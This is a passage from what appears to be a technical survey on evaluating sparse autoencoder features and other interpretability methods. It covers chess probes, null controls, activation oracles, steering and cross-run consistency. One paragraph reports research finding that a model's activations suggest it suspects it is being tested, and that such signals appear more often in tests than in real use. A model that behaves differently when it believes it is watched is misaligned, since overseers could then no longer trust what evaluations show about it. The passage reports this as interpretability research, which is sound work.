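Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates both pieces but misses most positions that contain only one of them. Together, the features can therefore be used to recover most of the board, even though few match a single piece on a single square.

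These scores leave out chess pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game you can guess where most pieces are from the number of moves played. When Karvonen and colleagues included those pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

They also tested properties that matter for strategy. The table gives F1 scores for a selection:

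| Property | Probe | Best feature, trained network | Best feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The 0.96 for the queen means very little, because a random network that had learned nothing scored 0.93. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so much of the answer can be predicted from the move number. The perfect score for check is also less impressive than it looks, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and the network may have read the answer from its input. En passant, a special pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain moves, is better evidence, because the notation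 doesn't show when it is available and the random network scored almost zero.

Even the probes did badly on forks and pins. The network may not encode these concepts linearly, or at all, in which case no dictionary could have found them.

### A dictionary made from the answers

Chess players' concepts may also not be the ones the network uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) therefore studies a task that other researchers had already analysed: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which involves sentences such as one where Kristi gives Juana a mango. According to that analysis, the model relies on who receives the object, who gives it, and which of the two the sentence mentions first.

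With these facts as labels, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand. The direction for "the receiver is John" is the average activation over sentences where John receives the object, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{John}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{receiver is John}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They reconstruct an activation as the overall average plus three such directions, one for each fact. This dictionary is a yardstick for what is possible when the builder knows the answer. An SAE doesn't have to contain the same directions, but it should be able to do the same jobs:

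- If its reconstructions replace the real activations, the model should still prefer the right name.
- If only the average and the reconstruction error remain, the preference should disappear.
- Removing one feature and adding another should change one fact, for instance from John to Mary, and leave the others alone.

They judged an edit by whether the model produced the same next word as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence about Mary. A dictionary could pass this test without separating the three facts. With about 100,000 features, it could have one for every combination of the facts, and swapping a single feature would then overwrite everything. To detect this, they also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

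Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on the first two jobs but were much worse than the yardstick at editing. TopK SAEs came close to the yardstick, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. An SAE with its directions frozen at random values did significantly worse at editing, so the learned directions were not arbitrary.

However, the SAEs that did well were trained only on sentences from this one task. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did poorly on the first two jobs and even worse at editing. Someone looking for unknown concepts usually has to train on general text, because she doesn't yet know which task would reveal them.

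The editing scores also somewhat favor the SAEs. The SAEs came closest to the yardstick when an algorithm could choose whichever features best turned the old activation into the desired one. They fell further short when the algorithm had to choose the features whose activity best matched "John" and "Mary", as an interpreter who relies on names would.

### Concepts that occur together

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary keeps several known concepts apart. They generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar and labelled each by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also set how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. If nearly all the scientific sentences are positive, a dictionary might learn one feature for both.

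On Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models, the features looked well separated at first. Most features responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over many features. A probe kept improving substantially until it had at least ten features. Probes with access to the labels matched the concepts considerably better than any SAE, and for most methods the match got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5.

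Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. For each value of a concept, they found the feature with the largest estimated influence on it, set that feature to five times its highest normal strength, and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed. They defined selectivity as

$$S = \frac{|\text{change in the target value}|}{\sum |\text{change in each value of the other concepts}|}$$

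With a correlation of only 0.1 in the training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for all three reported SAE designs. At 0.25, the changes in the other concepts add up to four times the intended change. The four concepts have 11 values in all, so each unrelated value would change about half as much as the target. The most selective features scored up to 1.21. Raising the correlation to 0.9 made little difference in most cases, so correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

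Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00), so the features don't interfere with one another, but each has side effects of its own.

The test may explain part of this. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum produces activations that the model never otherwise encounters. The feature that best detects a concept is also often different from the one that most influences the output, and the test steered only the latter. Still, people who relabel a feature as a control for "positive sentiment" would also be inferring influence from detection.

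### Edited photographs

An interpreter can also change the input and check whether the feature's activation changes accordingly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They began by matching features to human annotations of 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of everyday object in photographs. Because a concept may be split among several features, their method picks the feature that best fits an attribute, sets aside the photographs it accounts for, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops after three features, or earlier if the match no longer improves. Because larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

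They then had an image generator change one thing in each photograph. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, an attribute changed, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 other pairs, an object disappeared. Write 1 if any of the features matched to an attribute is active and 0 if none is. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the attribute that the edit added and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change for the one it removed. A perfect score is 2 for birds and 1 for objects, because nothing was added to the object pictures.

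Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, as they should. But for trained ones, a better match with the annotations didn't always mean a better response to the edits. On CLIP's activations for birds, TopK SAEs matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For objects, the response also declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four designs. This may be because the additional features follow something that usually accompanies the attribute, such as the bird's species, which the edit doesn't change.

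The edits are imperfect. Reviewers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed and rejected about 11%. The test also shows only whether a feature responds to the attribute, not whether CLIP uses the feature.

### From known concepts to unknown ones

Suppose a researcher had labels for only the most common 5% of the 3,200 artificial features. A BatchTopK dictionary recovers little except the most common 7 to 9%, so it would find nearly all of her 160 labelled features and appear to work very well. She would have no way of knowing that it had missed more than 90% of all the features.

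Labels for real concepts are probably skewed in the same way, because people name what they often encounter and annotators label what they can agree on. Building a test can increase the skew. For the bird edits, Klotz and colleagues selected the three attributes of each kind that were most frequent and that annotators were most confident about. People are the largest object category, partly because the image generator removes them reliably. Computer mice dropped out because none of their edits passed review.

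Success on known concepts is not a strict upper limit for unknown ones, however, because some unlabelled concepts are neither rare nor difficult. A network may constantly use something people never needed a word for, and a dictionary might find it easily. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the features they couldn't match represent backgrounds or other low-level properties of images.

An interpreter can count how often a feature is active even if she doesn't know what it means, so she can compare it with known concepts that are about equally common. If the same dictionary reliably recovers those concepts, she has some reason to trust the feature. She has hardly any if all the known concepts are a hundred times as common as the feature. Other factors matter besides frequency, since the chess dictionaries found chances to capture en passant far more easily than pins, which are much more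 common.

A more basic problem is that most of these tests check whether a known concept has a matching feature, while an interpreter needs to find out whether a given feature matches any concept. A dictionary of 4,096 features could have a perfect feature for each of the 768 chess properties, and its coverage score would not measure whether the other 3,328 features match anything. The scores also depend on labels to pick the best feature out of thousands, and nobody has labels for an unknown concept.

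Failures on known concepts generalize to unknown ones more safely than successes do. A probe for whether a chess player could give check had an F1 score of 0.93, but the best SAE feature scored only 0.54. Since a dictionary can miss a concept that is so easy to read from the activations, finding no feature for another concept doesn't show that the network lacks it.

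## Which checks need no labels, and can meaningless features pass them?

The tests on chess boards and bird photographs all needed labels. Without labels, a researcher can still measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, whether a description predicts when a feature is active, whether new inputs that fit the description activate it, and how the model's output changes when she changes the feature. To interpret these scores, she also needs to know how meaningless features would score.

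### Reconstruction

The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It equals 1 if the dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Researchers also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much its predictions suffer. For example, suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with rebuilt activations, and rises to 8.0 with zeros in their place. The dictionary then does 0.2/5.0, or 4%, of the damage that wiping the layer would do.

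A good score shows that the dictionary as a whole keeps most of the information the model uses, but not that any single feature means anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decoder can undo any reversible mixing of the features. Two features that each blend speech and music can therefore score as well on reconstruction as a separate feature for each. Sparsity rules out many such blends, but the tests on artificial data showed that it doesn't rule out enough of them.

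### A description that is too broad

Automated interpretation tests features one at a time. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues use, the language model GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from up to 15 texts that strongly activate it. A separate copy of the model then gets the description and 100 texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. It predicts which texts activate the feature, and the score is the share it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. Other versions ask the judging model to predict how strong the feature is, as Simon and Zou did for proteins, or to check whether the highlighted words in a text are the right ones.

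Suppose a feature responds only to mentions of maternity leave, but its description is "employment". All 50 activating texts are about employment, so the judge gets all of them right. If 4% of ordinary texts are about employment, about two of the 50 random texts will be too, and the judge will get only those wrong, scoring about 98%. The correct description, "maternity leave", would score 100%, so the test hardly distinguishes the two descriptions.

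The two descriptions are nevertheless very different. If one text in 10,000 mentions maternity leave and 400 fit the description "employment", only one of those 400 activates the feature. The test doesn't show this because half of its texts activate the feature and most of the others are about unrelated subjects such as volcanoes and football. If the 50 contrast texts were all about other aspects of employment, the broad description would score 50% and the correct one would still score 100%.

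*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses a data set with contrast texts of this harder kind. For the concept of references to JSON, a data format, the hard texts include code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON. The data set has 36 random contrast texts for each concept but only two to eight hard ones. Hard ones take more work to write, and the writer must already suspect what the description might confuse with the real concept.

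Contrast examples also matter when a model writes the description. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For artificial faces, these pairs produced slightly better descriptions than random contrast images did, with an average F1 score of 67.2% against 65.9%. The descriptions were worse for tissue slides (60.5% against 68.4%) and satellite images (65.2% against 69.6%). This may be because some concepts are hard to remove from an image. Glasses can be removed from a face, but it isn't clear what should replace the water in a picture of open water.

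### The judge's vocabulary

Automated interpretation depends on human concepts even though it seems to need no labels, because the judging model supplies them every time it reads a description. Suppose a feature perfectly tracks a pattern that people have no word for. If the best available phrase fits 25 of 50 activating texts and none of 50 random ones, the feature scores (25 + 50)/100 = 75%. The maternity-leave feature scored higher, at 98%, with the wrong description. An interpreter who kept only the highest-scoring features would therefore discard the concepts that are new to her.

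Meissen and colleagues' results fit this worry but don't prove it. For directions taken from probes trained on labelled face attributes, automatically written descriptions scored 85.2% to 87.5%, close to the true labels' 88.2%. The score therefore works for concepts that people have already named. The SAE features above scored much lower, which could be because they are meaningless mixtures or because they are consistent patterns that are hard to put into words.

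Even the true labels didn't score 100%, because the probes' directions didn't match the attributes perfectly. A middling score can therefore come from either a bad description or a bad feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem by adapting the existing methods to work without descriptions, and compares the results with human ratings. For instance, one could show a judge four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. A judge can sometimes see that four texts belong together without being able to say why, so this is a fairer test for concepts that have no name. But the judge must still notice the resemblance, and success shows only that the texts have something in common, not what it is.

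### Making new inputs to fit the description

A feature's description can also be tested on new inputs, which should activate the feature if they fit the description. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* for neurons near the end of image classifiers. They collect the 20 images that most activate a neuron, crop them to the regions it responds to, group the crops, and match each group with phrases from a list. They then use an image generator to make new pictures from each phrase, and measure how often these activate the neuron. For neuron 162 of one network, two phrases fitted the original images, but generated pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time and pictures of "small round beards" only 26%.

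The phrases that Ji and colleagues chose for each neuron activated it 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. The comparison slightly favours their method, which discards phrases that fail the same test. The candidates came from a list of about 3,000 common words, so the method could not propose a concept outside human vocabulary.

This test catches descriptions that are too broad. If the maternity-leave feature were described as responding to employment, ordinary texts about employment would almost never activate it. But the test misses descriptions that are too narrow. If the feature responds to parental leave of any kind, every new text about maternity leave activates it and the description looks perfect. The test with random contrast texts would detect this error. If a fifth of the activating texts were about fathers, the judge would get ten of the 50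 wrong and the score would fall to 90%. An interpreter should run both tests, since the one with random contrast texts misses descriptions that are too broad.

Neither check is good at separating concepts that usually occur together. An image generator prompted for a curly coat will probably draw a dog, so a neuron for curly-haired dogs would pass as a neuron for curls.

### Models that put activations into words

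In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) skip features and train language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, they trained a model to play a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game from the model's activations. The researchers could check the answer because they had trained the model on the word themselves.

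Most answers are harder to credit to the activations. An oracle may reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem in an earlier method of the same type by asking it for facts such as the currency of a country that the text mentioned. The method's average accuracy was 64% for Llama 3, the same as that of an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the text.

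They then trained a model to recover the text from the activations, and gave the imperfectly recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which did at least as well as the activation reader on four of the six kinds of question. In a further experiment, the activation reader had information that the model under study lacked. The reader tended to answer from its own information and attribute it to the other model. An auditor checking a model for dangerous knowledge could therefore get a confident "yes" that reflects the reader's knowledge instead.

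Retrieval is another baseline. Balasubramanian and Feizi stored 26 million activations with their source texts and let a language model look up the stored activations closest to a new one, subtract what those had in common, and search again. This covered 1.9 times as much of a passage's main concepts as SAEs did and 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle, as scored by a judging model. For congressional bills, they first had to add some legal documents to the store. Much of what these trained methods report may be only that an activation resembles those from texts on a certain topic, such as music.

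#### Checking the words by rebuilding the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a successor whose main training needs no correct answers. One language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. After training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the original activations.

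This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even meaningful. Training could produce a private code in which "rabbit" means Tuesday, and the reconstruction would be just as good. In practice the text stays readable because both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and a penalty discourages large changes afterwards. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstruction already explains 30% to 40% of the variance. This method therefore also relies on human concepts, which come from the summaries instead of a judge.

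The explanations contain mistakes. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations at several neighbouring words. They therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses and look for other evidence.

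In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the writer's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to inspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. The faulty data exists independently of the explanations, so finding it is good evidence that they reflected something real.

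In another case, the model had just written or read the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the explanation suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and often used "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

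The explanations also include claims that Claude suspects it is being tested, which nobody can check against an independent record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims appear more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers make a test more realistic. This supports the claims, but a model that merely registered how artificial a text looks would produce the same pattern.

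### Dictionaries with random parts

A null control runs the same test on something that ought to fail it. Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of SAE with random parts and trained the rest as usual:

- In a Frozen Decoder SAE, the directions used to rebuild activations are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each one.
- In a Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder's weights are random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each feature. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.
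- In a Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That is an angle of about 37 degrees.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. In automated interpretation, the baseline scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE 0.90. They also ran two tests that do need labels. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it does so. Causal editing swaps some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The results for one common SAE design were:

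| Test | Ordinary SAE | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The two comparisons use different baselines, the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing, each the best baseline at its task.

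The probing result is probably the easiest to explain, because with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match nearly any concept fairly well by chance. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. At a later layer of the same model, the ordinary SAE scored only 0.51, so its near tie with the baselines there isn't very informative.

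The ordinary SAEs were usually better, by small margins. Across 30 comparisons with three training runs each, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each feature can move much closer to a true feature than chance would place it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the decoder's directions being able to line up with a given true feature is below 10<sup>−315</sup>, but this applies only to exact alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from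 0.8 to 0.95, which limits similarity with other directions to about 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The Frozen Encoder is a cleaner control for automated interpretation because what activates its features is random. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7, so the test does separate this baseline from an ordinary SAE, but those features still got descriptions that worked reasonably well. One of them had to do with kindness and people's good qualities, and an interpreter who found it in an ordinary dictionary would have no reason to doubt it.

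### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. They also tested a version that kept only the trained word vectors and randomised the other weights, and one that used the models' weights from before training.

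In the largest model, the descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word in the trained model's input with fresh random noise, so that a repeated word was represented differently each time. Scores then fell almost to chance. So the test can fail, but features can pass it even when the network has learned nothing.

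The features differed in a way that the scores didn't register. Many features of the random networks responded to just one word or a few, and "the word *leave*" is an easy description to write and to apply. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word $t$ in the texts that activate it most. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) A feature that responds only to "leave" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract matters. In the random networks it stayed lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy isn't enough by itself, though, because the features from the noise control had high entropy too.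 An interpreter should look for a feature that covers many different words and still has a description that predicts its activity.

### Are these features really meaningless?

Text has structure of its own, and a random network doesn't necessarily destroy it. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

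$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $z$ are the same and just as sparse. An SAE could recover them and correctly describe the text, even though the network learned nothing. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, small random networks made even unstructured noise easier to describe with few features, so some of the sparsity may come from the architecture. They don't settle whether the text or the architecture contributes more in language models.

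This reply also applies to the random dictionaries. A little of the Frozen Decoder's success came from the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions behind the table's figures to match the spread of real activations. When they drew directions evenly from the whole space instead, the variance explained fell from 57% to 43%, and the probing score fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

The controls also don't show that the features of ordinary SAEs are wrong. If a good dictionary and a bad one both score 0.9, the test can't distinguish them, but the good dictionary is still good. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The chess dictionaries did far better on the trained network than on a random one, but showing this required labels.

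### What steering adds

All the description scores measure correlation, but steering can show a causal effect. If adding more of a direction $v$ to the activation reliably produces more refusals, then $v$ affects refusals.

Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. They distinguish this from the claim that the model represents refusal, meaning that the model itself uses $v$ as a variable for refusal when it works out its answers. For example, $v$ might be an equal mixture of a refusal direction and a politeness direction, which someone counting only refusals wouldn't notice. It might also push the activations somewhere they never normally go.

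Researchers often blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about the internals of models in 50 papers, and found that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. They attribute this mostly to loose terminology rather than unreliable results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that none of the ten papers they examined had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. Authors instead reported that their method scored well on some test, as though that were enough to support the claims.

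Steering also depends on human concepts, because somebody has to recognise the change in the output. If a feature has no name, the interpreter doesn't know what to look for. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and you need a magnet to tell them apart. A feature might seem to do nothing only because nobody has tried it on the right kind of text.

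Joshi and colleagues suggest that a direction that can control a model is better evidence if it works on new kinds of text, affects the named concept without disturbing others, and, ideally, has the effect that a hypothesised algorithm predicts when it is changed together with other variables. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model has a feature for maternity leave could switch it on for applicants who never took any, then check whether the model makes the same decisions when she instead adds a line about maternity leave to their applications. If the decisions match for many kinds of job, and the feature doesn't also change how the model treats part-time work, she has a strong case, but she can run this comparison only because she knows what to write in the added line.

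## Does agreement between separate dictionaries and models show that a concept is real?

A researcher who can't put a feature into words can still train a second dictionary, or study a second network, and check whether the same feature appears there. If it appears under independent procedures, it is unlikely to be an artifact of the procedure.

Suppose a second run would find a feature again 90% of the time if the feature reflects something in the network, and 1% of the time if it is an artifact of the first run. Finding it again then multiplies the odds that it is real by 90. But if both runs share the cause of the artifact, the second run might reproduce an artifact 90% of the time too, and finding the feature again would leave the odds unchanged.

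Chance is easy to rule out as the reason two features match. In the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small's activations, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions. A similarity of 0.7 must therefore have a common cause, which could be the concept or something else the two runs share.

### What "independent" requires

Separate SAE training runs can share a random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial random weights, without their users realising it. Researchers matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope, and the matches looked good. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that the Gemma Scope team told them every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.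 Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on this.

What agreement can show depends on what differed between the runs:

| What differs | What agreement makes less likely | What could still mislead both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | An accident of the starting point | The SAE's objective, its training texts, the network |
| Dictionary size | A side effect of one size | The SAE's objective, its training texts, the network |
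| Training texts | A quirk of one collection of texts | The SAE's objective, the network |
| Network | A quirk of one network | Similar training data, architecture or objectives |

### How to match features

A dictionary's features have no meaningful order, so the interpreter has to match features between dictionaries by similarity. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the closest one in the other dictionary, but several features can then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose $a_1$ has similarities of 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.75 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.8 with $b_1$ and 0.2 with $b_2$. The simplest rule pairs both with $b_1$, but the algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because 0.75 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.2. On real dictionaries, the two rules give almost the same results.

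Researchers usually count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is quite lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between them. A feature in one dictionary can match a feature in a second, and that feature can match one in a third, even when the first and third features are at right angles.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same texts in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

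Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in automated interpretation. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the second SAE for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of about 0.1. The citation pattern is probably real, and the second SAE probably used its features for other patterns. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

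A position paper from the same year is more optimistic. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. Their measure averages the similarities of the best one-to-one pairing $\sigma$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(a_i, a'_{\sigma(i)})\right|$$

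A score of 0.80 is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that the dictionaries have in common. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

Song and colleagues also tested whether consistency is a good substitute for accuracy. They generated data in eight dimensions from 16 true features, three of them active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size. Agreement between runs rose along with agreement with the true features. TopK SAEs reached 0.97 agreement with the true features, and standard SAEs reached 0.63. By a rough calculation, two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs did little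 better than chance. The test shows that consistent SAEs can be right when nearly every condition of the uniqueness theorems holds, but it doesn't show that they are right when those conditions fail.

### Features that always come back, and features that never do

If a feature appears in two training runs, an interpreter can't tell whether it always appears or recurred by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a given SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained it. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain it and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

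Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. More of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words (39%, against 11% for stable features), and fewer mentioned phrases.

Stability across seeds also distinguished a trained model from a random control, which automated interpretation had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although descriptions of the features could still score well. This is some evidence against the idea that SAEs on random networks simply recover the structure of the text, because that structure would be the same for every seed.

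A real feature can still be unstable across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Different runs recovered the same plane but different directions within it. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the activations don't determine which directions generated them.

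Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that each unstable feature comes from a set of true features crowded into a small region. Still, discarding every unstable feature would probably mean losing some real concepts. Rare concepts are at particular risk, since unstable features were active on 0.18% of words on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the features active least often tended to have no match.

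An SAE can also become more stable by describing the activations less well. On GPT-2, 81% of the features in standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty were stable and almost none were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with about as many active features. The standard design was less consistent than TopK in Song and colleagues' artificial data, so neither design is always more stable.

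### Changing the size of the dictionary

Peng and colleagues' recovery principle holds that a small dictionary learns the most common atoms first. From this they predicted that features of small SAEs should persist in larger ones, that SAEs trained on different texts should share features, and that broad features that disappear through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts.

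In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. This is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries keep splitting features into narrower ones. But the percentage depends on how many features the SAE uses at a time. The 4,096-feature SAEs used 32, while the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller Gemini SAE use 128 as well, its percentage fell to 58.7%.

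They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed:

| Size | Features matched in a run with another seed | Features matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The second column fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less. The first row shows that at least 32.6% of the features in the smallest SAE reappeared with a new seed but were missing from at least one larger SAE. If true features persist in larger SAEs, then about a third of the smallest SAE's features were reproducible but not true features.

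This can happen because a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. One feature in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature Gemini SAE responds to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. Changing the seed doesn't add features, so the new dictionary may well contain the same mixture. Similarly, with absorption, if the SAE objective makes it optimal for a "dog" feature not to activate on labradors, every successful run should have that flaw.

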